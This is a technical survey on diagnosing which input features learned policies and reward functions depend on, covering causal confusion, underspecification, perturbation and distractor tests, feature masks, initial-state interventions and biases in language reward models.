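# Diagnosing which features a learned policy or reward depends on

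## What it means for a policy or a reward to depend on a feature

Engineers often build systems that act, such as driving programs and robot arms, by training them on records of what people do or prefer. These records contain the reasons behind people's choices, along with whatever happened to accompany those reasons, such as a dashboard light or a background colour. A trained system can rely on these accompanying details instead of the reasons and still score well on every test drawn from the same records. Diagnosing feature dependence means finding out, before deployment, which properties of the input, called features, the system's behaviour depends on. Researchers use "depends on" for at least four different relations between a system and a feature, and a method that detects one can miss another.

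### Policies, rewards and how people's behaviour shapes them

The standard theory describes the world as a series of states. A state, s, describes the situation at one moment, such as the positions and speeds of the cars on a road. The agent takes an action, a, and the world moves to a new state, s′. This step is called a transition. A policy, π, is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to what it does. A reward, r, is a function that assigns a number to states and actions, and the total reward for a whole run (a trajectory, τ) is the sum of the numbers along it. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. This search is called optimising a reward.

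A programmer can write down the reward for a video game, but nobody has a formula for considerate driving, so engineers try to infer the intended objective from human behaviour. The reward the designers intend is called the ground-truth reward. It has an exact form only in test settings, where experimenters write it themselves and hide it from the learner.

Behavioural cloning skips rewards altogether. It treats demonstrations as pairs of a state and the expert's action in that state, and picks the policy that reproduces the actions best:

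π̂ = argmin over π of E[ℓ(π(s), a)]

Here E is the average over the demonstrations and ℓ is a penalty for each mismatch.

Other methods learn a reward first and optimise it afterwards. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrations would be optimal behaviour. Preference-based reward learning shows a person two trajectories and asks which is better. It usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, write as

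P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(τ_B)) / [exp(r(τ_A)) + exp(r(τ_B))]

If trajectories A and B have equal reward, the probability that the person prefers B is one half. If B's reward exceeds A's by 2, the probability is about 0.88. Training adjusts the learned reward to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. Test accuracy is the share of new pairs that the learned reward ranks as the person did.

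### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example of learning the wrong thing this way. In the example, two policies learn to drive by imitating the same human driver. One receives a camera image of the windshield and dashboard, and the other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. A light on the dashboard turns on whenever the driver brakes, so it predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, and the policy that receives the full image learns to brake when the light is on. Both policies fit the recordings well, but on the road only the one with the masked dashboard brakes for a pedestrian, because the other depends on a light that comes on as a result of braking.

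Reliance on a feature that accompanied the demonstrator's reasons in the data, but was not one of them, is usually called causal confusion. A learned reward can show it too. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) adapts the indicator example to a reward that gives credit for braking while the indicator is on. A policy trained on that reward would probably be unsafe.

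The pattern in the car example also appears in measured results. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a realistic driving simulator in which one cloned policy received the car's recent path and an otherwise identical one did not. The policy with the path predicted held-out expert actions better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it drove little more than half as far and collided about twice as often, though the collision counts varied considerably. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives an example with a physical robot, which had to pull a book off a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. In the demonstrations, a white background was associated with the horizontal pull. When the experimenters kept the background white, the robot succeeded only 44 per cent of the time, often pulling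 horizontally and letting the upper book fall.

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue that "causal" does not belong in the name "causal confusion". The learner in de Haan and colleagues' benchmarks observes every relevant variable, so there is no hidden common cause, and behavioural cloning would recover the expert given unlimited data covering every state. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues attribute the problem to feedback. The policy's own actions determine its next inputs, so an early mistake leads to states the expert rarely visited, where the policy makes more mistakes. With an error rate of ε per step, the total error over T steps can then reach T²ε, compared with about Tε for a learner that can keep asking the expert for corrections.

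The brake light example gives their argument some support. Every recorded stop begins with a moment when the driver brakes while the light is still off. If a stop lasts thirty frames, a policy that copies the light gets one of them wrong. The data therefore contain evidence against relying on the light, but very little, and it comes at the start of each stop, where it matters. Spencer and colleagues grant that a hidden cause, something the expert sees and the learner does not, would cause failure even with unlimited data. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) cites a later proof that, in this case, methods that learn only from recordings come to depend on the confounded features, while certain methods that also learn from their own runs can eventually recover the expert's behaviour. The dispute matters for choosing a cure, but for diagnosis both sides describe the same defect, a policy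 that depends on a feature whose link to the right action breaks once the policy is in control.

### Why held-out accuracy cannot separate correlated features

A very small example shows the problem in pure form. An agent makes a single choice among options. Each option has two features, x and z, and the ground-truth reward is simply x. In all the data, z happens to equal x. Suppose the learned reward has the form

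r̂ = w·x + (1 − w)·z

Substituting z = x gives r̂ = x for any w. Weights of 1 on x and 0 on z are correct, while weights of 0.2 on x and 0.8 on z put most of the weight on the wrong feature. Both have zero error on the training data and on any held-out data where z = x, so collecting a million more such options would not distinguish them.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this condition underspecification and compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. Training produces one of many possible solutions, and arbitrary details determine which one. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, they trained sets of models that differed only in choices such as the random seed. The models performed about equally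 well on held-out data, but their performance varied on stress tests designed to probe particular properties. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show theoretically that several reward functions often fit demonstrations and comparisons equally well, even with infinite data.

Relying on the wrong feature sometimes improves held-out accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. A surgeon may know things that the photograph does not show, so the ink carries extra information, and the most accurate predictor on such data has to use it. But the ink is absent in deployment. Similarly, giving the driving policy access to its recent path improved its held-out score but made it drive worse.

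Distinguishing x from z requires an option in which they differ. A rating of just one option with x = 1 and z = 0 would determine w. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) therefore recommends that people collecting preference data deliberately vary the underlying factors instead of taking whatever comparisons arrive. If the model has already been trained, x and z must be separated by testing it on options where they differ.

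### Four senses of "depends on"

Predictive dependence is the weakest relation, and a feature has it when knowing the feature helps to predict the output across the data. In the two-feature example, z predicts the learned reward perfectly even if w = 1 and the function ignores z. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) give a real example in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They trained a linear model to predict mortality within five years from the age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference of 25,535 people. They then divided the credit for its predictions among features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. One version of the rule preserves the correlations in the data, and it assigned credit to body mass index, which the model never received. The version that breaks those correlations assigned it none. Chen and colleagues defend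 the first version for studying mortality and the second for studying the model.

Confusing the two purposes can lead to the wrong repair. In the bookshelf experiment, one method for finding bad demonstrations trained classifiers to tell failed runs from successful ones. It appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book, which was present when the robot failed, rather than to the white background that triggered the wrong pull. A method that traced the failures to the demonstrations that caused them identified the horizontal pulls on white, and rebalancing the data accordingly raised success to 84 per cent.

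A more careful statistical analysis of the recordings doesn't solve the problem either. De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input of a simple control task, MountainCar, and measured how many bits of information each input carried about the expert's next action. The two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the added feature, which the expert did not use, carried 0.654. Once they took the preceding state and action into account, all three fell below 0.03, so a standard algorithm for discovering causes would have ruled out the true causes along with the added feature. This happens because the past determines the present state in such tasks, so the present state adds no further information about the expert's next action.

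A feature is decodable if a probe, a small model trained for the purpose, can read it from the network's internal activations. Networks carry a lot of information that they don't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes read grammatical properties such as tense about equally well whether or not the network's task required them. A network can also use information that a probe reads poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both mismatches in a vision network that counts objects in an image. In the middle layers, a probe did poorly at reading the count from the patches containing objects, yet transplanting those activations from an image with a different count changed the network's answer. In the last layers, a probe could read the count from the same patches with over 90 per cent accuracy, but transplanting the activations did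 not change the answer. They studied only one network, on synthetic images of squares and rectangles, but Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, report something similar in a language model. Of the 100 internal features that a truth probe weighted most, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive.

If z equals x throughout the data, a probe trained to read z may be reading x instead, and its accuracy will be the same either way.

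A policy or reward has output dependence on a feature when changing that feature, with everything else fixed, changes the output. Setting a feature to a chosen value is called an intervention, written do(z). If r̂ = 0.2x + 0.8z, raising z by 1 raises the reward by 0.8. In the car example, someone switches the indicator on by hand and watches whether the car brakes. De Haan and colleagues note that the same experiment on the human driver would have exposed the confusion immediately, since the driver would ignore the light.

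This is what most people mean when they say that a model relies on something. Neither this sense nor predictive dependence implies the other. A feature can predict the output without affecting it, as body mass index did, and a feature that never varied in the training data predicts nothing but may change the output a great deal once it varies. One weakness of this sense, which Chen and colleagues observe, is that changing one feature alone can produce inputs that could never occur, such as a slim waist with a very high body mass index, and a model's response to an impossible input may be of little interest. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add that showing that a component matters does not show what it does. When researchers disable part of a language model, later parts can partly compensate, so the measured effect combines the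 disabled part's own contribution with the rest of the network's reaction.

A reward depends behaviourally on a feature if holding the feature's contribution to the reward constant and optimising again in the same environment produces a policy that behaves differently. Whether it does depends on what the environment allows. A cloned policy has no reward to optimise, so the nearest equivalent is to let the policy run, with each action affecting the next input.

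Take the learned reward 0.2x + 0.8z again and let the agent choose any option in the square where x and z each lie between −1 and 1. Both weights are positive, so the best choice is x = 1, z = 1. The ground-truth reward is 1, the most anyone could get. Now restrict the options to the disc x² + z² ≤ 1. A weighted sum reaches its maximum over a disc in the direction of its own weights, which gives

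x = 0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.24, z ≈ 0.97

In the square, the agent can maximize both x and z, but on the disc, more z means less x. The misplaced weight therefore lowers the ground-truth reward on the disc to 0.24, although 1 was available.

| Weight on x | Weight on z | Error when z = x | x chosen in the square | x chosen on the disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.97 |
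| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | any value | 0 |
| −0.2 | 1.2 | 0 | −1 | −0.16 |

The choice in the square does depend on z, because a reward of x alone would not have determined z. This dependence does no harm, since the choice of z there does not change the ground-truth reward. Regret, the ground-truth reward lost by following one policy instead of a better one, is 0 in the square and 0.76 on the disc. Intervening on the reward function gives 0.8 in both cases.

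The disc also shows why optimisation finds the flaw so readily. Among options on the disc that resemble the data, with z = x, the best has both features at 0.71 and scores 0.71 under both rewards. Optimisation instead selects an option that scores 0.82 under the learned reward and 0.24 under the ground-truth reward. Tien and colleagues use the term reward misidentification for cases where a learned reward has low test error but optimising it gives poor ground-truth reward. They produced it in simulated robots with learned rewards that ranked more than nine in ten held-out pairs correctly.

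Dependence on a feature can also be harmless. Michaud and colleagues trained a reward in a small grid world with one goal square and moved it to a world with two. Its outputs changed drastically, but policies trained on it did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. They also described a world where it would fail completely, one containing an object that deletes the goals, because the learned reward function rewarded the absence of a visible goal. Potential shaping is an extreme case of harmless dependence, since it can change a reward's values everywhere without changing the optimal policies.

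### Two hard cases

A learned reward can also depend on a relevant feature in the wrong way. In one task that Tien and colleagues studied, a robot brings a spoon to a patient's mouth, and the reward should depend on the distance between the two. Let d be the position of the spoon along a line through the head, negative in front of the face, zero at the mouth and positive behind it. Leaving out the other terms, the ground-truth reward is −|d|, but the learned reward was closer to d. These functions are identical in front of the face, and nearly all the training runs approached from there, so the data included little from the region where they differ. At d = +0.2, behind the mouth, the ground-truth reward is −0.2 and the learned reward is +0.2, so the robot maximizes the learned reward by pushing the spoon past the mouth.

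This reward depends on the position of the spoon relative to the mouth in every sense that matters, which is what a designer would want. Even an intervention gives a reassuring result if the tester moves the spoon slightly while it is in front of the face, because the reward rises as the spoon gets nearer. Deleting irrelevant inputs does not help, since the fault lies in how the reward uses a relevant one. The definitions reveal the fault only with a finer list of features. If d is split into a size, |d|, and a side, front or back, the fault shows up as dependence on the side, which the ground-truth reward ignores. A tester who does not think of the side as a feature will not look for this dependence.

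The other difficulty is that some features matter only in some contexts. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) studies household robots, with features such as the robot hand's distance from a stove or a person. Distance from the stove matters when the stove is hot, so intervening on it in a kitchen with the stove off will show no dependence, even if the reward is good. If we average over many kitchens, the result depends on how many had the stove on. A feature that is good in one context and equally bad in another can have an average effect of zero even though every decision depends on it.

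Conversely, context can make a sound dependence look erratic. In a second task from Tien and colleagues, a robot scratches an itch, and a touch counts as scratching only if it lands far enough from the previous touch and with limited force. None of these quantities is very informative without the others. Tien and colleagues suspect that reward models come to depend on one or two features that correlate with success throughout a run, rather than on such combinations. An adequate statement about dependence therefore has to specify the feature, the size and direction of the change made to it, and the situations in which it was changed.

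### Why "spurious" is a judgement about the objective

Measuring a model that computes 0.2x + 0.8z can establish the 0.8 weight on z, but whether that weight is too high depends on what the designers wanted, and that information is not in the model. If the designers had wanted z, the same function, with the same activations and the same response to every intervention, would be mostly right.

Definitions of a spurious feature that don't mention anyone's intentions tend to depend on them anyway. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, counts an attribute as spuriously correlated with a label if the label's probability changes when the attribute is present. It usefully distinguishes all such attributes in the data from the subset that the trained model exploits. But the words that ought to decide the label also fit the definition, so somebody has to choose which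 attributes to put on the list. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) requires that a spurious signal have "no meaningful connection" to the process that generates the task's data, so its definition depends on someone's judgment of which connections are meaningful.

Statisticians have a stricter definition, by which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. Machine learning researchers seldom use it. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) surveyed 287 papers on the subject and found 12 that did. The others objected to a correlation because it would not hold on new data (126 papers), because it was irrelevant to the task (104), because it could do harm (80) or because a human would not use it (53), with some papers giving several reasons. A correlation can be spurious by one of these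 standards and not by another. The height of the tide and the brightness of the night are both effects of the moon, so their correlation is spurious by the statistical definition, but it is stable enough to predict with. Even if the only requirement is that a correlation hold on new data, someone must decide which new data count, because any correlation breaks in some imaginable dataset.

A finding of causal confusion in a policy or reward requires both a measured dependence and a statement from the designers that they did not want it. That statement can be hard to obtain even in the standard example, a car that decides to brake because it was braking a moment ago and so gets stuck at a green light. Spencer and colleagues, who describe this failure, also say that some dependence on past actions is often essential, because without it control would be jerky. The designers therefore have to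 judge how much dependence is too much based on how the car should drive.

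## Changing one feature of an input and holding the rest fixed

A tester can check whether a model's output depends on a feature using only recorded inputs. To test whether a driving policy relies on the brake light, the tester takes a recorded camera frame with a clear road and the light off, edits the frame so that the light is on, and runs both versions through the network. If the probability of braking rises from 0.02 to 0.9, the policy depends on the light. The same test works on a learned reward. It is hard to make an edit that changes only the light, and to know how much an unrelated edit would have changed the output.

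### The procedure and its formula

A perturbation test has five steps:

1. Name the feature, precisely enough that two people would agree on its value in a given input.
2. Choose replacement values that cover the range the system will meet. Small movements of the spoon in front of the patient's face, for example, would never expose a reward that goes wrong behind the mouth.
3. Set the feature to a replacement value and hold everything else fixed.
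4. Record the change in the policy's action or in the learned reward.
5. Make an edit of equal size to something irrelevant, and compare the two changes.

Averaged over many inputs, the effect of a feature z is

effect(z) = E[ d( f(s with z set to z′), f(s) ) ]

Here f is the policy or the learned reward, s is a recorded input, z′ is a replacement value, and d is the distance between the two outputs. E averages over inputs and replacement values. Because d is never negative, a feature that raises the output in one context and lowers it in another still has a positive average.

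For the reward r̂ = 0.2x + 0.8z, an edit of size 0.5 has an effect of 0.4 for z, 0.1 for x and 0 for any feature outside the formula. The effect is rarely exactly zero in a neural network, which is why the fifth step matters. If covering the brake light with a grey patch changes the probability of braking by 0.10, and covering an equal area of blank dashboard changes it by 0.09, the test has mostly measured how the network responds to grey patches.

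The tester also needs an edit that ought to change the output. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes robot policies that act much the same way when the camera image is completely masked. Such a policy would pass every test that edits an irrelevant object, because it barely uses the image. With a learned reward, the tester should check how an edit changes the ranking of actions as well as their reward values. An indicator that adds 5 to the reward of every available action has an effect of 5 but doesn't change which action is best.

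For very small edits, derivatives can replace trial and error. If the state is a list of n numbers and the action a list of m numbers, a small edit Δ changes the action by approximately J(s)Δ, where J(s) is the matrix of partial derivatives of the action with respect to the state. Christie, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning*, point out that when n is larger than m, at least n − m independent directions of edit have no first-order effect. A policy with 20 state numbers and 7 action numbers therefore has at least 13 such directions in every state, but they can differ from one state to the next. In their example, a robot learning to close a coffee machine should respond when the machine moves but not when a nearby banana does. An ordinary cloned policy can be unaffected by the banana in one state and react to it in a neighbouring one, so a test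 on a single frame proves little. When Christie and colleagues trained a policy so that neighbouring states shared the directions that have no effect, its average success rate on three real manipulation tasks rose from 18 to 57 per cent with no additional data.

### Edits that change too little or too much

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) studies agents that play video games and sorts edits by what they change. A distortion, such as blurring part of the screen, alters pixels but not the situation in the game. A semantics-preserving edit, such as mirroring a symmetrical scene, alters the situation but keeps the concept that the tester cares about. A fat-hand edit unintentionally alters that concept too. For example, moving the player's character to another part of the screen also changes its distance from everything else.

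Distorting a feature, such as by blurring the brake light on a dashboard, can make a policy seem to depend on the feature when it doesn't, or hide a dependence that exists. No real dashboard shows a blurred brake light, so a large change in the output may only be a response to the blur. A blurred red light is also still reddish, so the output of a policy that depends on redness may not change at all, and the tester will then wrongly conclude that the policy doesn't depend on the light.

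Semantics-preserving edits depend on the tester's idea of the concept. Suppose the tester moves the lit indicator from the left of the dashboard to the right and the car no longer brakes. The policy has no general concept of a lit indicator, but it may depend entirely on bright pixels in the old position. Some edits also change the correct output. If the image of a road is mirrored, the policy should steer in the opposite direction, so giving the same output would be a fault.

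A "fat-hand" edit changes more than the intended feature, so the effect it produces may be caused by another feature. The most realistic way to switch off a brake light in a simulator is to release the brake, but that also changes the car's speed. Shadows are a subtler case. D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026) note in *It's Not Just More Demos* that a shadow can be irrelevant in one state and show where an object is in another. Deleting the shadow may remove evidence that a good policy should use, in which case the test raises a false alarm.

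To check claims about what Atari agents look at, Atrey and colleagues changed variables inside the game and had the game redraw the screen. This avoids distortions because every resulting image is one the game could have produced. The method can still produce fat-hand edits, which change other features along with the intended one, and it can't be used on photographs because nobody has their underlying variables.

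### Distractor tests on recorded camera images

Image generators now make fairly realistic edits to photographs. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used one to edit the opening frames of recorded robot runs by adding a trash can, placing a person by the table or recolouring the background. A second model chose the best of four attempts or rejected them all. The researchers then measured how far each edited picture was from the training pictures in the policy's internal representation, and predicted the failure rate from the share of edited pictures that were unusually far away.

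They checked the predictions against more than 500 trials on a real robot arm, covering twelve changes and two policies. Predicted success rates differed from the measured ones by 0.10 on average for one policy and 0.19 for the other. Some results were hard to guess. Changing the height of the table by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65 to about 10 per cent, while a person standing close by made little difference.

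The method has known limitations. Edits to the lighting left the shadows unchanged, and the overhead and wrist cameras received inconsistent versions of the same added object. Edits also cannot show changes that a camera would not see, such as a heavier object. Predictions from real photographs of the altered scenes had larger average errors (0.20 and 0.21) than predictions from edited pictures, but they used only a fifth as many pictures, so the comparison does not show how much error the editing added. A more serious limitation is that distance from the training pictures measures only how unfamiliar a picture is. A policy can still act correctly on an unfamiliar picture, and the score does not establish which feature drives the action.

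D'urso and colleagues stay closer to the formula above. They pair each recorded observation with an altered one in which the correct action is the same, and compute what they call action drift:

drift = average over time steps of ‖N(action on altered input) − N(action on clean input)‖

N rescales each part of the action by its statistics in the demonstrations, so that no part dominates because of its units. The tests used two simulated policies, one that passes a cube between two arms and one that stacks cubes. They altered surfaces, lighting, nearby distractors and the material under the objects, at four levels each, and also included six combinations of these changes. The policies succeeded in 96 and 90 per cent of unaltered runs, but averaged 30 and 32 per cent over the 22 altered conditions. Ranking the conditions by drift gave nearly the same order as ranking them by failure rate, with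 rank correlations of 0.88 for passing and 0.95 for stacking.

The two policies had different weaknesses. Distractors reduced the stacking policy's success to zero, while changed surfaces left it at 71 per cent. Changed surfaces lowered the passing policy's success the most, to 9 per cent. A tester therefore can't assume that one policy's weaknesses apply to another.

The good correlations depend on edits that preserve the correct action, which D'urso and colleagues ensured by hand. They also describe how drift can be misleading. A large drift may be an equally good alternative action, or an error the policy would soon recover from. A small drift may grow as each action affects the next input, or it may lead to hesitation that isn't visible in any single frame. Distractors can also be more informative if they share one property with the target. In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues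 (2026) found in full runs that distractors with matching colours most often misled a robot about which object to pick up, while those with matching shapes most often misled it about where to put the object.

### One policy trained over many masks

Editing a policy's input shows what the policy depends on, but not whether the demonstrator depended on the same thing. De Haan and colleagues tried to determine that experimentally on five tasks: MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The demonstrations came from experts trained with reinforcement learning.

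In the confounded version of each task, the learner also received the expert's previous action. In MountainCar and Hopper, this was an extra number in the state, at a position unknown to the learner, and in the games it was a symbol drawn on the screen. In the control version, random noise replaced the extra number, and the game screens had no symbol. Policies from both versions had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, and in Pong the confounded policy had the lower held-out loss. When run on the tasks, however, the confounded policies either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the control policies or failed completely.

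To search for the expert's true reasons, de Haan and colleagues used masks. A mask G is a list of zeros and ones, one per feature, that determines which features the policy receives. With n features there are 2ⁿ masks, too many to train a policy for each, so they trained one network for all of them:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

The symbol ⊙ denotes multiplying each feature by its entry in the mask G. Each training step drew a random mask, and the network learned to imitate the expert from the remaining features. The network also received G as input, so it could distinguish a masked feature from one whose value was zero. Changing the mask after training gives a new policy without further training.

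They chose the mask in two ways. The first used trial runs. They played an episode under one mask G, recorded the total score, and fitted a linear model, score ≈ w·G + b, to all the results so far. They then drew the next mask with probability proportional to exp(w·G), so features that went with high scores appeared increasingly often. The second used expert queries. They looked for states in which the masked policies disagreed most, because a state in which every mask leads to the same action cannot help to choose between them. They asked the expert what to do in those states and scored each mask by its agreement with the answers.

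They compared these with three alternatives. Dropout masks features at random during training but uses every feature afterwards. DAgger repeatedly has the expert label states that the policy has reached. GAIL trains a policy in the environment until its runs resemble the expert's.

| Method | MountainCar and Hopper | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Masks chosen by trial runs | Close to the unconfounded policy after tens of runs | Matched it on Pong and UpNDown, improved on Enduro |
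| Masks chosen by expert queries | Closed part of the gap with few queries | Ineffective |
| Dropout | Helped, but clearly less | Helped only on UpNDown |
| DAgger | Needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper | – |
| GAIL | Did as well on Hopper after about 1,500 runs; not tried on MountainCar | No better than chance |

On MountainCar and Hopper, the search kept the true causes and dropped the previous action. For Pong, de Haan and colleagues gave random values to the features the mask had excluded, then turned the result back into images. The symbol changed, but the ball and paddles stayed in place.

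This requires a good list of features. For the games, they compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, using a network trained to put separate factors into separate numbers. To test how much the separation mattered, they applied a fixed rotation to the MountainCar state, so that every number mixed the true causes with the previous action. The score fell from −137 to −145 after 30 trial runs, and from −140 to −165 after 20 expert queries. With mixed features, no mask can remove the previous action without also removing part of what the expert used.

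The trial runs also need a score from the environment, and designers often turn to imitation because they have no such score. Expert queries need an available expert, and Spencer and colleagues object to the method partly for that reason, though they grant that it can require far fewer queries than DAgger. The chosen mask also describes what a good policy needs rather than what an existing policy uses, so a tester diagnosing an existing policy would still have to edit the features that the mask excludes and see whether the policy responds.

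Masks have since been applied to newer robot policies. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) describes a policy that learned spurious links between distractor cubes and its task. A version that also learned a map of which observations should influence the action succeeded in 82 to 88 per cent of runs in unfamiliar scenes. A policy trained on randomly varied scenes succeeded in 91 per cent, but only when the variations resembled the test scenes.

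### Setting the starting state instead of asking an expert

Later researchers tried to do without both the expert and the score. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) hides whole objects at random during training, and outperforms de Haan and colleagues' method on the confounded Atari games. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) object that this kind of training reduces reliance on a nuisance feature but doesn't eliminate it. Their method instead relies on choosing how each run starts, which experimenters can usually do.

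In the middle of a run, nearly all variables are correlated because past states and actions have influenced them all. At the first step, no earlier states or actions exist to create these correlations. If the experimenters draw the starting state at random, they also remove its dependence on any hidden factor that would normally influence both the state and the nuisance feature.

The algorithm uses many expert runs from random starts. For each observed feature, it searches for a state variable that is statistically dependent on both the feature's initial value and one of the expert's actions in the next few steps. If it finds none, it masks the feature. In the car example, the experimenters would randomise the speed and the distance to a pedestrian. The driver's braking depends on the distance, but the brake light is initially unrelated to either, since nobody has braked yet. The algorithm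 therefore masks the light.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, as the number of runs grows without limit, the algorithm almost surely never masks a feature that influences the expert. They also prove that randomising the starting state never stops the algorithm from finding a correct mask that it would have found with ordinary starts. In one class of systems, where a hidden factor sets both the nuisance and part of the starting state, randomising lets the algorithm find a mask it would otherwise miss.

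The proofs assume that causal relations stay the same over time, that the expert uses only features that derive from the underlying state, that the expert's reactions begin within a fixed number of steps, and, as a technical condition, that probabilities vary smoothly. The random starts must also be able to produce every possible state. A driver who watched the brake light would violate the second assumption, because the light displays the last action and not the state. The algorithm could then mask something the driver used.

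The algorithm is also not guaranteed to find every nuisance. Suppose a controller must balance a pole that casts a shadow. The shadow and the expert's action both depend on the pole's angle, so the algorithm keeps the shadow even if the expert never looks at it. The method works for traces of past actions, like the brake light, but it cannot separate by-products of the present state from the real reasons for the expert's action.

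Pfrommer and colleagues ran experiments in which a marker showed past actions. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, a coloured square showed the last force applied. In Reacher, which uses a two-jointed arm, the position of a red dot showed the last two torques. On both tasks, the masked policies did much better than ordinary cloning and approached the performance of policies for which a person had covered the marker. A gap remained on Reacher, which the researchers attribute to imperfect separation of the features.

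If the causal diagram is already known, no test is needed. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* derives the mask for a maze-walking robot from such a diagram, excluding a compass that the wind disturbs. Even with the right inputs, a cloned policy reached 89 per cent of the expert's success in a medium maze, 71 per cent in a large one and 31 per cent with a humanoid body, because small errors accumulated. So a poor trial run alone is not evidence that a policy depends on the wrong feature.

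### Redundant cues

Changing one feature at a time can miss a dependence when either of two features is enough to produce the same output. Suppose a learned reward is max(x, z), and the tester starts from an input where x = z = 1. Setting either feature to 0 leaves the reward at 1, but setting both to 0 reduces it to 0. Similarly, a car could brake whenever the brake light was on or the speedometer was falling, so when both cues were present, covering only one would not change its behavior.

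Adding a cue instead of removing it helps here. From an input where x = z = 0, setting z to 1 raises the reward from 0 to 1. Data in which x always equals z contain inputs with both cues present and inputs with both absent, so a tester who tries adding cues as well as removing them will find this dependence. Trying both also works for min(x, z), where only removal changes the reward. But both edits can fail with other functions. If the reward is 1 when at least two of three cues are present, removing one cue from a full set changes nothing, and neither does adding one to an empty set. Only changing two cues together reveals the dependence. The 30 features used for Pong form 435 pairs and over a billion subsets.

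Editing random subsets of features together is a compromise that can reveal redundant cues. Zhang and colleagues divide a robot's camera images into patches, blur a random subset, and measure the squared change in the action. They repeat this for 100 subsets and score each patch by the average change when it is blurred. Suppose the action is max(x, z), where the cues x and z are in separate patches, both equal 1, and drop to 0 when blurred. If each patch is blurred independently with probability q, the action changes only when both cues are blurred, so x and z each score q. A patch with no influence scores q², because both cues are sometimes blurred at the same time as it is. At q = 0.3 the scores are 0.30 and 0.09, so the redundant cues stand out, but only in comparison with an irrelevant patch.

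Blurring random subsets of patches fails when there are many copies of a feature. If any one of ten patches is enough to trigger the response, a random subset blurs all ten only about six times in a million, so 100 subsets will almost certainly miss the dependence. An object that covers ten patches can have this problem, which is a good reason to hide whole objects.

Zhang and colleagues measured what share of the most influential image patches lay in irrelevant parts of the scene. Across 41 tasks and five random seeds, this share had a correlation of −0.77 with success, the strongest among the five cut-offs they tried for "most influential". The correlation does not show that reliance on the background caused the failures, because many of the tasks were absent from training, and unfamiliarity could both reduce success and scatter the influence across the image.

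De Haan and colleagues' search uses a linear score that gives each feature a single weight, so it can mishandle combinations of features. If runs succeed with x, with z or with both, each feature gets a positive weight and the search keeps both, which is harmless. If runs succeed with exactly one of the two and fail with both or neither, a fit over all four masks gives each feature a weight of zero, and the search has no basis for choosing among the masks.

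D'urso and colleagues found that combined changes can affect a policy very differently from single ones. The stacking policy succeeded in 71 per cent of runs with altered surfaces and 41 per cent with altered material under the cubes, but averaged only 3 per cent over the six combined conditions. Four of the six included distractors, which made the policy fail even on their own. But even if those four all scored zero, the other two, which combined only surfaces and material, averaged at most about 10 per cent. The combinations used the harsher levels of each change, which accounts for some of the drop. The passing policy did better under combined changes (39 per cent success) than under single ones (27 per cent).

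## Edited texts as tests of language reward models

A language reward model scores a response to a prompt with a single number. Developers usually make one by training an existing language model on pairs of responses that people have compared. They then use the scores to train a chatbot or to pick the best of several answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores. A tester can therefore change one attribute of a response, keep the content, score both versions and treat the difference as the effect of the attribute. Using a second language model to do the rewriting makes it practical to test thousands of texts, but that model rarely changes only what the tester asked for.

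### Why length and tone predict preference

Long answers tend to contain more of what the user asked for, and careful answers often come with headings and lists. A rater who can't check a claim may take confident wording as a sign that it is true, and most people like to hear that they are right. Length, formatting, confidence and flattery therefore help predict which response a rater will choose, although padding or praise doesn't make an answer better. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, flattery and overconfidence persist despite earlier work on them.

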